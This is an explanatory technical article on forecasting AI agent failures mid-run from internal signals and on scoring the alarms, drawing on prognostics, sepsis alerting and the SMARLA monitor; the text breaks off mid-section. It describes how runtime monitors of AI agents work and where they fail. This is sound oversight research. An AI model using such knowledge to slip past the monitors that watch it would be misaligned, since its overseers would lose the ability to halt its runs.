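# Forecasting failures of AI agents from their internal uncertainty signals

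## What it means to forecast an agent's failure, and the internal signals used

An AI agent works on a task over many steps, choosing each action after observing the result of the previous one. Agents steer simulated cars, move robot arms, book flights and repair software. Because each step builds on earlier ones, an agent can make a mistake long before anything visibly goes wrong. Failure forecasting means raising an alarm during that interval. The alarm can be based on the agent's outward behaviour or on numbers that its neural network computes while choosing an action, such as the probability of each word it writes or the reward it predicts. Researchers usually call these internal numbers uncertainty signals, although some of them measure something else.

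The value of an early alarm depends on what the agent can do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* highlights, among other factors, an action's stakes and reversibility. A clumsy biography for a website does little harm, but it is hard to undo a money transfer or restore a deleted record.

### Runs, failure events and lead time

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. In the standard setup, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), the agent at step $t$ is in a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then returns a reward and a new state. The agent picks actions according to a policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A run, also called a trajectory, episode or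 rollout, is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to outcome. For a language-model agent, the state is mostly text. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the state into a log of messages and tool results, which the agent can read in full, and the condition of outside systems such as a database, which the agent sees only through tool calls.

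Suppose a coding agent is given a bug report that exported invoices show the wrong date for customers in California. The cause is a faulty time-zone conversion, but at step 3 the agent misreads the report as a complaint about date format. From step 4 to step 39, it competently rewrites the code that prints dates. At step 40, the project's tests run and fail.

The failure event is the step at which a run counts as failed, here step 40. (If an agent wiped a customer database at step 20, the failure event would be step 20, even if the run continued.) The trouble began earlier. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) defines a "decisive error" as the earliest step whose correction would still have allowed the run to succeed, which is clearly meant to pick out step 3. Taken literally, the definition is too broad, because a fresh start from step 1 might also succeed if the agent reads the issue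 properly the second time. In practice, for runs that failed naturally, the label depends on a majority of language-model judges agreeing that the step contains a substantive error.

Lead time is the number of steps or seconds between a correct alarm and the failure. In the invoice run, which fails at step 40, an alarm at step 12 has a lead time of 28 steps. Published work sometimes uses other reference points. Cerveira, Domingos and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring lead times for failure prediction*, count from the fault to the failure. That is 37 steps in the invoice run, the longest lead time possible for an alarm responding to the misreading. *ReAP* (2026), a work on monitoring robots, averages $(t^* - t_{\text{alarm}})/T$ over the failures caught, where $t^*$ is the step an annotator marks as the onset of the failure and $T$ is the length of the run. With the onset at step 3, the alarm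 at step 12 scores $-9/40$. A lead-time figure means little unless its reference point is stated, since this alarm comes 28 steps before the failure but nine steps after its onset.

Cerveira and colleagues point out that the time before a failure must also be long enough for both the prediction and the preventive action that follows. At five seconds a step, 28 steps take 140 seconds, which is plenty for an automatic rollback but too little for an engineer who is away from their desk.

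### Hard task, bad run, finished failure

Three questions get mixed up in this field, and they call for different evidence.

One can often judge whether a task is hard before the agent starts, from the text of the issue, the size of the code base or the record of earlier attempts. Whether a run is going wrong is a question about the current attempt only. Suppose the agent tries the invoice bug ten times and misreads the issue in four of them. The task is the same each time, so no fact about it can distinguish those four runs from the other six. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) links each of these questions to a decision. Knowing how hard a task is helps in choosing where to allocate computing power, while deciding whether to stop a run in progress requires knowledge about that run. Failure detection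 is a third problem, which is to recognise a failure once it has happened or the run has ended.

Failure prediction means warning of a failure before it happens. Salfner (2012), in *Proactive Fault Management*, a lecture on computer systems, describes it as using measurements taken while a system runs to identify situations that will probably lead to a failure. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on system logs, gives the usual formal definition, which is to estimate the probability of a failure between $t$ and $t+H$ from everything observed up to time $t$, for a chosen horizon $H$.

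Prediction and detection can be hard to tell apart when a monitor notices a mistake the agent has already made, such as the misreading at step 3. In Salfner's terms, a fault leads to an error inside the system, and the error may lead to a failure that outsiders can see. A monitor that notices the misreading therefore detects an error and predicts a failure. Not everyone uses the terms this way. Partnership on AI applies "real-time failure detection" to any monitoring that follows an agent as it works and can halt it, which covers a good deal of prediction. In practice, prediction and detection differ in what can still be done afterwards. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) contrasts diagnosing a failed run and trying again with raising an alarm mid-run, which sends the agent back to a checkpoint before it delivers an answer.

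Elapsed time is another confounder. If the agent has a limit of 40 steps, a run still unfinished at step 38 is likely to fail whatever its internal state, and a step counter would be enough to flag it.

### The signals and what each one needs

Most monitors compute a number at each step and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes quite different monitors for robot policies in this form. They differ mainly in what is needed to compute the number.

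Ensemble disagreement needs several models. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the basic recipe: train a handful of networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting weights. Where the data were plentiful the networks should end up agreeing; elsewhere their different starts have more room to show. If member $m$ of $M$ predicts $\mu_m(x)$ for input $x$, and $\bar\mu(x)$ is the average prediction, the disagreement is the variance

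$$D(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

An ensemble of $M$ models requires $M$ rounds of training and $M$ computations at every step, and developers rarely train several versions of a large language model. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists substitutes that need less computation, including ensembles that vary only a small set of add-on weights. Another common substitute is to sample one model several times and check whether the answers match. Because the samples share one set of weights, they show only the spread of that model's outputs and give no information about what a differently trained model would have done.

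Many agents trained by reinforcement learning already estimate their expected return, which can serve as a forecast. The return is the reward from step $t$ onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1: $G_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under the agent's policy $\pi$, $V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t=s]$. The Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Suppose the coding agent earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=1$. The true value is then the probability of success, and a drop in the estimate is a direct forecast of failure. With $\gamma=0.99$, a certain success 37 steps away has a value of about 0.7, so the estimate also changes with the time remaining. This signal requires a trained value network,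 which a language model trained only to predict text does not have.

Value uncertainty is how unsure the agent is of its value estimate, which is separate from how low the estimate is. Five Q-networks that all output 0.1 consistently predict that failure is likely. If they instead output 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, their mean is 0.5 and their variance is 0.08, so their outputs don't show whether the agent is likely to fail. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) writes this uncertainty as $\sigma_q^2(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}_{\theta_0}[Q(s,a,\theta)]$, the variance across Q-networks trained from different random initial weights $\theta_0$.

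Disagreement among Q-networks can give earlier warning than measures of immediate novelty such as random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and a large copying error marks an input as unfamiliar. For example, an agent may move along a chain of familiar states, with a policy that will take a never-tried action at the third. A novelty measure stays low until the agent gets there. The Q-networks' estimates can already diverge at the first state, because the return they estimate includes the unknown consequences of that action.

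For language models the cheapest signals are token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability $p_i(v)$ for every candidate token $v$ at each position $i$. Token entropy, $H_i=-\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$, is zero when one candidate has all the probability and large when many share it. Perplexity uses only the $N$ tokens $w_i$ that the model actually wrote:

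$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i(w_i)\Bigr).$$

If every written token had probability one half, the perplexity would be 2. Both measures can be calculated from probabilities the model already produces as it writes, provided the company running it discloses them, but Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models do not provide them consistently. Both also mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about substance, since a model may waver between two names for a variable while having no doubt about the bug. A forecaster must also combine thousands of token values into one number for the run. An average over 40 steps would hide a brief spike in uncertainty at step 3. A maximum would preserve the spike, along with any fluke, and a sum grows with the length of the run.

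Hidden activations are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, several thousand at each layer in a mid-sized language model. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. In the linear case it weighs the activations $h_t$ at step $t$ and squeezes the total into a probability of failure,

$$\hat p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h_t+b)}} .$$

Researchers record finished runs, label each as failed or successful, and fit $w$ and $b$ so that $\hat p_t$ is high on the failures. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled failures. Such a probe doesn't really measure uncertainty, because the fit uses whatever distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. That may be the agent's confusion, but it may equally be the subject matter of the hard tasks or the number of steps.

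An anomaly score can be built without any examples of failure. The method computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (how the activations vary, singly and together) of activations from successful runs, then measures how far a new step lies from that mean. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes the textbook version, the Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{(h_t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h_t-\mu)}$, among its baselines. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses a simpler distance, the number of standard deviations from the mean, averaged over all dimensions. It scores each run by its highest step score and sets the threshold so that a chosen fraction of successful runs would exceed it. Because a running maximum can only rise, long runs have more chances to exceed the threshold for reasons unrelated to failure. An unusual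 step is also not necessarily wrong. The agent's first project in an obscure programming language will look unusual even if it goes well, while the invoice run may look normal because fixing date formats is routine work.

Many studies also ask the model how confident it is, in words or as a percentage. The answer is generated text, not an internal signal, but it belongs in the comparison. Asking takes almost no extra compute and works with any model, so an internal signal is hard to justify unless it predicts failure better than the model's stated confidence.

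### Two kinds of uncertainty, neither of them a failure probability

Some uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge (the literature says "epistemic"). Perhaps the model has never met this project's time-zone library, and more training data would help. Other uncertainty comes from chance ("aleatoric") and remains however much the model has learned: a test that fails at random one time in twenty, or an issue so vague that two readings are equally fair. If each ensemble member predicts a variance $\sigma_m^2$ as well as a mean, the total splits in two, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out:

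$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x]=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{chance}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{lack of knowledge}} .$$

The right-hand term is the ensemble disagreement from before. Token entropy from a single model doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which matters because they have different remedies. An agent should ask the user about an ambiguous issue, but check the documentation when it lacks knowledge. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either kind depending on the choice of model or inputs. The split is even less clear for agents. An unreliable tool looks like pure chance at the moment of the call, but as Lin and colleagues observe, the agent can reduce this uncertainty by repeating the query or checking a second source.

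Even a perfect measurement of both kinds of uncertainty would not give the probability that the run fails, because an agent can be confidently wrong. If the training data held many issues in which a wrong date meant a formatting bug, five separately trained copies might all misread the invoice issue in the same way, with low entropy and no disagreement. The agent's uncertainty may not rise later, either. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how an early error, once in the history, becomes part of the context that the next step accepts. By step 10, the agent is treating the formatting theory as settled, so its later steps show little uncertainty.

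The reverse also happens. An agent unsure which of two modules is at fault can run a test, find out, and fix it. Multiplying step confidences does not solve the problem, because it assumes that errors are independent and that any wrong step is fatal. Under those assumptions, a run of 40 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, would succeed with probability $0.98^{40}\approx 0.45$. Real agents retry and repair, so a wrong step need not be fatal, and their errors are not independent. Lin and colleagues illustrate dependence with two steps that both succeed when the same coin lands heads. Each step has probability 1/2, so the product is 1/4, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds.

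### Scoring an alarm on ten runs

We therefore have to test whether a signal forecasts failure by comparing its scores with outcomes. Suppose ten runs have reached step 12, each with a risk score from some monitor, and four of them later fail. Run D is the invoice run. Run I is a failure in which the agent was confident but wrong.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
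| Risk score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Outcome | fails | passes | fails | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |

With the threshold at 0.45, runs A to E set off alarms. Three of those five fail, so precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 3/5. Recall, the share of failures that the monitor catches, is 3/4. The false alarm rate, the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, is 2/6. Raising the threshold to 0.65 improves precision to 2/3 and lowers the false alarm rate to 1/6, but recall falls to 2/4. The invoice run is one of the failures now missed.

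AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs of one failure and one success. Run A scores higher than all six successes, runs C and D each score higher than five, and run I scores higher than only run J. The failure scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.71.

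Unlike the other measures, precision depends heavily on how common failure is. If recall stays at 3/4 and the false alarm rate at 1/3, but only one run in twenty fails, then among 1,200 runs the monitor catches 45 of 60 failures and interrupts 380 runs that would have passed. Roughly nine alarms in ten are then false. Salfner cautions that frequent wrong predictions can leave a system less available than it would be without prediction.

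AUROC can reflect differences in task difficulty. If A, C and D came from hard tasks and most of the passing runs from easy ones, a monitor that used only task difficulty could do about as well. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore separate pooled AUROC, computed over many tasks together, from within-task AUROC. AUROC also doesn't account for time. The same ten scores at step 39 would still give 0.71, with only one step left in which to act. For this reason, engineers who forecast machine breakdowns also report a prognostic horizon, the time between when predictions first meet a set accuracy and the failure.

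## How engineering prognostics measures lead time against accuracy

Prognostics is the branch of maintenance engineering that estimates how long a machine will keep working, so that a mechanic can replace a part shortly before it breaks. Taheri, Kolmanovsky and Gusikhin (2019), in *Survey of prognostics methods for condition-based maintenance in engineering systems*, contrast this with two older approaches, replacing parts on a fixed schedule and replacing them after they fail. A car owner who changes the timing belt every five years may throw away a good belt, while one who waits for it to snap may break down far from a garage.

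Prognostics estimates remaining useful life, the time left before a system fails. If a run fails at step $T$, its true remaining life at step $t$ is $r^*(t)=T-t$. A prediction $r(t)$ often comes with a margin of error. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bearing with $120 \pm 15$ weeks left, where the range is a 95% interval.

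Averaging the errors over a whole run is a poor way to score failure predictions. *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, by Saxena, Celaya and colleagues, points out that early predictions are based on less data and cover a longer period, while accuracy matters more as the failure approaches. The paper's four measures, developed in a NASA aviation safety project, instead track how the predictions perform over time.

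### Four measures on one failing run

Suppose a run fails at step 40. Every five steps from step 10 onward, a monitor predicts how many steps remain before the failure. Its predictions start far too high and become more accurate.

| Step | True steps left | Predicted | Within ±8 steps | Within ±20% | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 48 | no | no | 0.40 |
| 15 | 25 | 32 | yes | no | 0.72 |
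| 20 | 20 | 23 | yes | yes | 0.85 |
| 25 | 15 | 17 | yes | yes | 0.87 |
| 30 | 10 | 13 | yes | no | 0.70 |
| 35 | 5 | 6 | yes | yes | 0.80 |

In symbols, the prognostic horizon, from the first accurate prediction to the failure, is

$$PH = T - t_i,\qquad i=\min\{\,j : |r(j)-r^*(j)|\le \alpha T\,\}.$$

The tolerance is a fraction $\alpha$ of the whole life, so its width stays the same. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $T=40$, it is 8 steps either way. The monitor's prediction first falls within this tolerance at step 15, so the prognostic horizon is 25 steps.

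For a monitor that outputs a probability distribution, Saxena and colleagues require at least a share $\beta$ of the probability to lie inside the band. Suppose each prediction in the table is the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 steps. About 58% of the curve lies inside the band at step 15, and about 83% at step 20. The horizon is therefore still 25 steps if $\beta$ is 0.5, but drops to 20 if $\beta$ is 0.7. If predictions enter the band, leave it and come back, the cautious choice is to count from the last entry.

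A constant band is generous near the end. At step 35, with five steps left, a prediction of 13 would still pass. Alpha-lambda accuracy is stricter because its tolerance is a fraction of the remaining life. It is a yes-or-no test at a chosen moment $t_\lambda = t_P+\lambda(T-t_P)$, where $t_P$ is the time of the first prediction and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1:

$$(1-\alpha)\,r^*(t_\lambda)\;\le\; r(t_\lambda)\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,r^*(t_\lambda).$$

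With $t_P=10$ and $\lambda=1/3$, the test is at step 20. The true remaining life is then 20 steps, and a prediction passes if it lies between 16 and 24, so the monitor's prediction of 23 passes. At step 30 the limits are 8 and 12, and its prediction of 13 fails, although it is also off by three steps.

Relative accuracy is a number rather than a yes or no. It is defined as $RA(t)=1-|r^*(t)-r(t)|/r^*(t)$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and negative when the error exceeds the true remaining life. The six values in the table average 0.72. Saxena and colleagues suggest weighting later values more heavily in such an average.

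The last measure, convergence, describes how quickly the predictions improve. One plots the error against time, finds the centre of mass $(x_c,y_c)$ of the area under the curve, and takes its distance from the point $(t_P,0)$:

$$C=\sqrt{(x_c-t_P)^2+y_c^2}.$$

A small $C$ means that most of the error came early. For the monitor in the table, if each error holds until the next prediction, the centre of mass between steps 10 and 35 is at about $(17.2,\,6.0)$ and $C$ is 9.4. A monitor that was always off by seven steps would score 13.0, and one that was always off by one step would score 12.5. Both scores are worse than 9.4, even though nobody would prefer the monitor in the table to the one that was off by one step. Convergence measures improvement, and a monitor that is good from the start has little room to improve. Saxena and colleagues apply it last, to algorithms that have passed their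 other tests.

### The cost of a late warning

None of these four formulas distinguishes an overestimate from an underestimate, yet the consequences differ. A mechanic who believes an engine has 30 flights left when it has 20 may leave it in service until it fails. The opposite mistake leads the mechanic to replace a working engine ten flights early.

The NASA score builds in this asymmetry. Researchers use it mostly on C-MAPSS, NASA's collection of simulated jet engines that run until they fail. With $d=r-r^*$, the predicted remaining life minus the true one, each prediction adds

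$$s=\begin{cases}e^{-d/13}-1 & \text{if } d<0\\ e^{\,d/10}-1 & \text{if } d\ge 0\end{cases}$$

to a total in which lower is better. Overestimating by ten flights costs 1.72 and underestimating by ten costs 1.16. Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, give this formula but call the negative errors "late" and say that they carry the steeper penalty. That is the wrong way round: a negative $d$ means that the warning came too early, and the formula charges less for it.

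Because the penalty grows exponentially, a single bad engine can decide a comparison. One prediction that is 40 flights too high adds a penalty of 53.6, about as much as 31 predictions that are each ten too high. The constants 10 and 13 suit engines that last a couple of hundred flights. In an agent run of 40 steps, an error of ten is a quarter of the run, so anyone applying the score to agents would have to choose new constants.

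### When an alarm is worth raising

The lead time $\ell$ must leave room for a response:

$$\ell \;\ge\; t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}.$$

Saxena and colleagues call the last moment that meets this condition the end of useful predictions. In the run that fails at step 40, each step takes five seconds. An automatic supervisor might need one step to register the alarm, two to have a second model read the log and two to restore a checkpoint, so any alarm up to step 35 is in time. An engineer who needs 60 seconds to see a message, 90 to read the log and 10 to roll back uses 32 steps, so the alarm would have to come by step 8, before the monitor has made its first prediction. Pausing the agent changes this calculation, since the failure comes no closer while the agent waits. Pausing is more practical for an agent editing files in a private copy of a project than for a robot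 arm in mid-swing.

The alarm must also save more than it costs. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that fail, $R$ the share of failures that get an alarm in time, and $F$ the share of successful runs that get a false one. Let $D$ be the loss from a failure, $c$ the cost of intervening in a run, and $e$ the share of timely alarms on failing runs that lead to a rescue. Raising alarms pays if the loss avoided exceeds the cost of all the interventions, needed and needless:

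$$\pi R\,e\,D \;>\; \bigl[\pi R+(1-\pi)F\bigr]\,c .$$

Dividing both sides by the number of alarms per run gives a shorter version, precision $\times\, e > c/D$.

Precision falls when failures are rare. Suppose 5% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures with false alarms on 10% of the successes. Out of 1,000 runs, it catches 45 of 50 failures and interrupts 95 of 950 successful runs, so only 45 of its 140 alarms (32%) are correct. If intervening rescues 60% of the failing runs it catches, the monitor is worth using as long as an intervention does less than about 19% of the harm of a failure. That condition is easy to meet when the failure is a deleted database, but it may not hold when the failure is a bug fix that the agent can try again.

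The value of $e$ is the hardest to know, and past records do not contain it. In a study of hospital alarms, *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) compared two hypothetical models with the same recall. One saves no one because it flags patients who are too ill to treat, while the other flags patients who would respond to treatment. Similarly, a monitor that reliably flags tasks an agent cannot complete would show excellent recall, but rolling back to a checkpoint would rescue almost none of those tasks.

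### How false alarms add up over a run

A monitor that checks at every step has many chances to be wrong. If it raises a false alarm at 1% of the steps of healthy runs, and the steps are independent, the share of healthy 100-step runs with at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63 .$$

If 5% of runs fail and the monitor catches 90% of those failures, a false alarm rate of 63% per run cuts precision from 32% to 7%. To limit false alarms to 5% of healthy runs, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 2,000 steps.

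Steps in a real run are correlated. An agent that looks confused at step 30 probably also looks confused at step 31, so false alarms cluster in fewer runs. In the extreme case, 1% of healthy runs set off the alarm at every step and the other 99% never do. The same 1% false-alarm rate per step can therefore correspond to very different rates per run, and a study has to report the per-run rate so that readers can decide whether to turn the monitor on. Some statistical methods also certify a threshold for a whole sequence of checks at once.

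### Lead time means little without recall

Studies usually compute lead time only over the failures that the monitor caught, as *ReAP* does for robots. This can make a worse monitor look better. Suppose a monitor warns of four failures with lead times of 30, 25, 6 and 3 steps, a mean of 16. A second monitor that warns of the first two equally early but misses the last two, which are the hardest cases, has a mean of 27.5.

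Sepsis research has many examples because hospitals want to treat this life-threatening reaction to infection hours before the diagnosis is obvious. *SepsisLens* (Ou and Li, 2026) compared eight learned models on 6,578 test admissions from a public database of intensive-care records. It reports the median lead time among detected cases, the share of sepsis cases with at least one alert beforehand, and the share of hours with an alert among patients who never developed sepsis. The table shows the results for four of the eight models.

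| Model | Cases caught | Hours with a false alert | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SepsisLens | 83% | 4.6% | 5.6 hours |
| GRU-D | 92% | 8.2% | 5.5 hours |
| SepsisCalc | 94% | 9.7% | 5.5 hours |
| RETAIN | 71% | 9.1% | 4.9 hours |

The first three have similar lead times. However, SepsisLens misses 17% of cases, while SepsisCalc misses only 6% but has twice as many false-alert hours.

Lead time also depends on the alert threshold. An alarm that went off at the start of every stay would have the longest possible lead time. With a looser threshold, SepsisLens reaches a median lead time of 7.2 hours and catches 99% of cases, but its alerts cover 22% of the hours of patients without sepsis.

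A fairer comparison fixes recall first. When Ou and Li set each model's threshold to catch at least 90% of cases, SepsisLens gave false alerts in 6.8% of hours and GRU-D in 7.2%. Most of the gap in the table came from SepsisLens's stricter threshold.

Lead time can also shrink while recall stays high. Without the data from before admission to intensive care, SepsisLens at the looser threshold still detected 99% of cases, but its median lead time fell from 7.2 hours to 1.8. Part of that drop may be due to the later start, since the earlier data also allowed alerts before admission.

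For an agent, one number that combines lead time and accuracy is the share of all failures that get an alarm early enough to act, which is the $R$ in the cost rule. If an intervention takes five steps, the first monitor in the toy example scores 3/4 and the second 2/4, so the first correctly ranks higher.

### Scoring the decisions instead of the predictions

Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, go a step further and score the monitor by the money its users would spend. They fix a rule that turns predictions into actions, such as "replace the engine if the chance of failure before the next inspection exceeds a threshold". They apply it to recorded machine lives and compute the average maintenance cost per machine divided by the average length of service, $R_{\text{cost}}$. Then they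 compare it with the cost under perfect foresight, where each machine gets its replacement at the last opportunity before failure:

$$M=\frac{R_{\text{cost}}-R_{\text{perfect}}}{R_{\text{perfect}}} .$$

$M$ is 0 for a perfect forecaster and grows with every breakdown and every flight lost to early replacement. In one test on 20 simulated jet engines, a simple threshold rule applied to a neural network's predictions replaced all the engines before they failed, after a total of 4,330 flights. Perfect foresight would have allowed 4,400, so $M$ is 1.6%. A more complex rule, using predictions from the same kind of network, replaced 13 of the engines one inspection earlier, for a total of 4,200 flights and an $M$ of 4.8%.

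A metric of this kind suits agents better than the four measures do, because it does not require a prediction in steps. Most agent monitors output a risk score, and a cost can be calculated for any score that can trigger an action. Take the 1,000 runs from before, with a loss of 100 per failure and a cost of 10 per intervention. Without a monitor, the 50 failures cost 5,000. With it, 27 rescues leave 23 failures, and 140 interventions bring the total to 3,700. A perfect forecaster with the same rescue rate would bring the total to 2,500. $M$ is then 48% with the monitor and 100% without it. If an intervention costs 20 instead, the total with the monitor is 5,100, which is worse than having no monitor. Because $M$ compares the monitor only with a perfect forecaster, a study should also give the cost of never intervening.

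The choice of threshold matters as much as the predictions. A common rule is to replace a part once the probability of failure before the next inspection reaches $c_p/c_c$, the cost of a planned replacement divided by the cost of a breakdown. This threshold balances the two costs up to the next inspection, but Kamariotis and colleagues note that it ignores everything after that, including the benefit of having a new part. In their simulation of 2,000 components with fairly uncertain predictions, the best threshold was below $c_p/c_c$ at every cost ratio. The benefit of restarting an agent is less certain, because the new run loses the earlier progress and may repeat the same mistake.

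On the jet engines, the best threshold was often much higher than the one the rule gives, because the models' risk estimates were too high. When breakdowns cost 100 times as much as planned replacements, the best threshold for the neural network was 0.85, while the rule would give 0.01. At 0.9, two of the 80 training engines failed and $M$ rose sharply, so a threshold tuned on a few dozen runs can be very close to one that performs much worse.

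Acting on a forecast can also require coordinating several steps. In another test, a replacement engine took 20 flights to arrive. For one engine, the rule ordered the replacement at flight 170 and removed the old engine at flight 180, leaving the aircraft without an engine until flight 190. The forecast was good enough, since the old engine would have lasted until flight 200.

### Where agents differ from machines

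Prognostics works best when damage accumulates. Taheri and colleagues describe a component passing from a stable zone into a zone of degradation, and Saxena and colleagues expect most physical faults to grow more or less steadily. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues built accumulating damage into the standard benchmark by imposing an exponential loss of flow and efficiency on every simulated engine. Real equipment degrades less regularly. Hakyemez and Gökhan found that their models explained about 89% of the variance in remaining life on the simulated engines, but at best 34% on hard disks from working data centres.

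Agents degrade even less steadily because they can recover. The agent fixing the invoice bug might reread the issue at step 12, notice that it concerns time zones and start again on the right file. Its remaining life had been 28 steps, but now the run doesn't fail. An alarm at step 11 would count as false, even though it was correct about the state of the run at the time. Saxena and colleagues left self-healing systems to future work.

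The moment of failure is also a problem. Kamariotis and colleagues assume that failure is evident when it happens, as it is when an engine stops. A coding agent can submit a wrong fix that passes every test, and the error may be discovered weeks later in a customer's accounts, or never. When the failure is a wrong final answer, its timing depends on when the agent decides to stop. A monitor could predict that step accurately by estimating how long the agent usually works, without any information about whether the answer will be right. The problem is worse for timeouts, because a simple step counter gets a perfect score on relative accuracy.

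The biggest difference between machines and agent runs is that most machines eventually fail, while many runs never do, so remaining useful life is undefined for a run that succeeds. One option is to keep only cases with a recorded failure, as Hakyemez and Gökhan did for disks. A model trained this way estimates when a disk will fail assuming that it will, which is little help in deciding whether to replace a disk that may be fine. Ou and Li instead set the time of onset to infinity for patients who never develop sepsis and predict whether onset will come within the next 3, 6 or 12 hours. Similarly, whether an agent run will fail within the next ten steps is defined for every run, including those that succeed.

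Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with times until an event, uses incomplete cases instead of discarding them. Its basic quantity is the hazard $h(t)$, the probability that a run fails at step $t$ given that it is still going. The probability of getting past step $t$ without failing is

$$S(t)=\prod_{k\le t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr).$$

A run that fails at step $T$ contributes $h(T)\,S(T-1)$ to the likelihood, the quantity that the fitting procedure maximises. A run that an operator switches off at step 30 is called censored, and it contributes $S(30)$ because it lasted at least that long.

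Taheri and colleagues list proportional hazards models among the statistical methods of prognostics. In the usual form, the failure rate is $h(t\mid x)=h_0(t)\,e^{w^\top x}$, where $x$ could hold an agent's uncertainty signals at time $t$. The baseline $h_0(t)$ is the part that depends only on elapsed time, and $w$ measures how much the signals raise or lower the failure rate among runs that have reached the same step.

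A successful run should be counted as a competing event with its own hazard, not as censored, because censoring assumes that the run could still have failed later. Suppose two of ten runs fail at step 10, six succeed at step 20 and the last two fail at step 40. Treating the successes as censored gives $S(40)=0.8\times 0=0$, which implies that every run fails by step 40. If success is a competing event, the 80% of runs that remain after step 10 split into 60% that succeed at step 20 and 20% that fail at step 40. The estimated share of failures is then 20% plus 20%, which matches the four in ten runs that failed.

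Saxena and colleagues describe a "paradox of prognostics", in which repairing a machine because of a forecast removes any chance of checking whether the forecast was right. Similarly, if a monitor stops the agent runs with the highest risk scores, it ends observation of those runs just when they were most likely to fail. Treating them as ordinary censored runs then makes the agent look safer than it is. Where a failure would do little harm, the simplest solution is to ignore a random sample of the alarms and see how those runs end.

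## Experiments with value estimates in reinforcement learning agents

A value estimate is a forecast of how much reward the agent will still collect. Few studies report how early such a forecast warns of failure. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) does so for a monitor that receives only an agent's Q-values and predicts whether the run will end in a safety violation, such as a collision.

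### How SMARLA turns Q-values into an alarm

The monitor first sorts states into groups. It divides each Q-value by a bucket width $d$ and rounds up, which gives every action in a state a bucket number:

$$b_a(s)=\lceil Q(s,a)/d\rceil .$$

Two states belong to the same group if their bucket numbers match for every action. With $d=0.2$, a state whose two actions have Q-values of 1.13 and 0.95 falls into buckets 6 and 5. A state with Q-values of 1.18 and 0.87 falls into the same buckets, so the two are grouped together even if their scenes look very different. In a simulated driving task, this grouping reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups.

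The monitor then represents a run as a list with a one for each group the run has visited so far and a zero for every other group. The list does not record the order of the visits. A random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a different random sample of the data, converts the list into a probability of violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of three tasks, on 2,200 to 4,000 finished runs that included 215 to 279 violations.

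At each step, the monitor averages the predictions of the $m$ trees and puts a 95% confidence interval around the average $\bar X(t)$, using their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\bar X(t)\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m}.$$

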